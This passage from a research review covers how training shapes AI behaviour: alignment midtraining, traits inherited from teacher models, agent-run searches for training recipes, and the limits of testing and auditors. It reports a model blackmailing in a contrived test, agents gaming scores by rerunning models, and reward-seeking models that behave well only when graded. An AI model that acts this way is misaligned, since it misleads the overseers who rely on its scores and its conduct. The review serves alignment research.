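Training on documents about AI behavior had less lasting effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one copy trained on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose well. Another trained on the same number of documents in which AIs chose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, without safety training.

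On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did worst. Those two scored about the same on most chat tests, though on one the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better. On tests of agents, all three copies had similar averages. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it later learned good behavior more efficiently.

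Traits can also come from the teacher model, which writes the example answers used in supervised training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two faults in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with answers from a different teacher removed both faults, but deleting those prompts did not. Filtering the data for bad examples may therefore fail to remove a trait.

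None of these experiments isolates the effect of architecture or optimizer on the spread of traits. Researchers could test architecture by pretraining a transformer and a state-space model on the same text to the same loss, then fine-tuning both on insecure code. They could test the optimizer the same way, by comparing AdamW with Muon. If traits spread through features that many situations share, a network with fractured representations might show less emergent misalignment, but good behavior would spread less too.

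### Behavioral recipes found by AI agents

Recipe search can target behavior as well as loss. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use answers from a stronger model.

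Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents had to improve performance on every benchmark. In a separate comparison, methods optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize.

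For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and the chosen ones also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The cleanest test was Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, because it was not used to choose these methods. On Petri, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

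The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers covered. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was selected for scoring highest among about 150, which inflates its score. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check on general ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

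Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published approach. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning a model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint's Petri score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so the result does not measure performance on unseen material. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the improvements survive extensive reinforcement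 learning on other tasks. The improvements might not last, because the effects of OpenAI's midtraining mostly faded after such training.

### Whether an unfamiliar recipe adds risk

Researchers cannot tell how a large model will behave by reading its weights, whatever recipe produced it. An unfamiliar recipe therefore adds risk only if using a familiar one provided some protection.

One view is that developers rely on regularities in place of an understanding they lack. They use them to guess which failures to look for, how far a good test result extends to other situations, and what a model will be like before anyone trains it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) states that evaluations of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and that the organization now prioritizes studying how training shapes behavior. If a new recipe broke the regularities, developers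 would lose this guidance when they had the least experience with their models.

The opposing view is that developers have to test every model anyway, because expectations have often been wrong even under familiar recipes. For example, the effects of OpenAI's midtraining did not carry over to realistic tests. On this view, a developer who never trusted regularities seen under familiar recipes is no worse off when they fail, and direct tests work on a finished model whatever its recipe.

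But tests also depend on regularities. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test conversations, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations, and the calculation is valid only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Applying the result to other situations assumes that good behavior generalizes to them. A reward-seeking model is a more direct problem, because it may behave well only when it expects to be graded.

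Developers increasingly use AI auditors such as Petri to test models before release, but these tests have weaknesses. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites findings that the auditors often create unrealistic scenarios and that production auditors largely fail on models that researchers have hardened against them. However, Rosu and Wang improved a small auditor through training until it matched a much stronger model's overall performance at finding hidden behaviors.

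Existing evidence does not establish either view of whether an unfamiliar recipe adds risk. Supporters of the first view must show that regularities predict behavior that tests miss, and that an unfamiliar recipe would break those regularities more often than ordinary changes do. Those who rely on testing must show that test results predict behavior in real use just as well when the recipe is new.

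The added risk also depends on what changes. A new optimizer with the same text and rewards would keep most of the ingredients that the four expectations depend on. A recipe without human text or written reasoning would remove two of those ingredients, and developers would find it harder to notice when a model was behaving well only because it was being tested.

Researchers could test both views with a forecasting experiment on models trained with recipes of varying familiarity. Two groups would predict how each model behaves in situations its tests did not cover. The first group would see only the test results, while the second would also see the recipe and the record of earlier models. If the second group predicted better on familiar recipes but lost that advantage on unfamiliar ones, the regularities had been providing real protection. If the two groups did equally well on all recipes,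 losing the regularities would add little risk.
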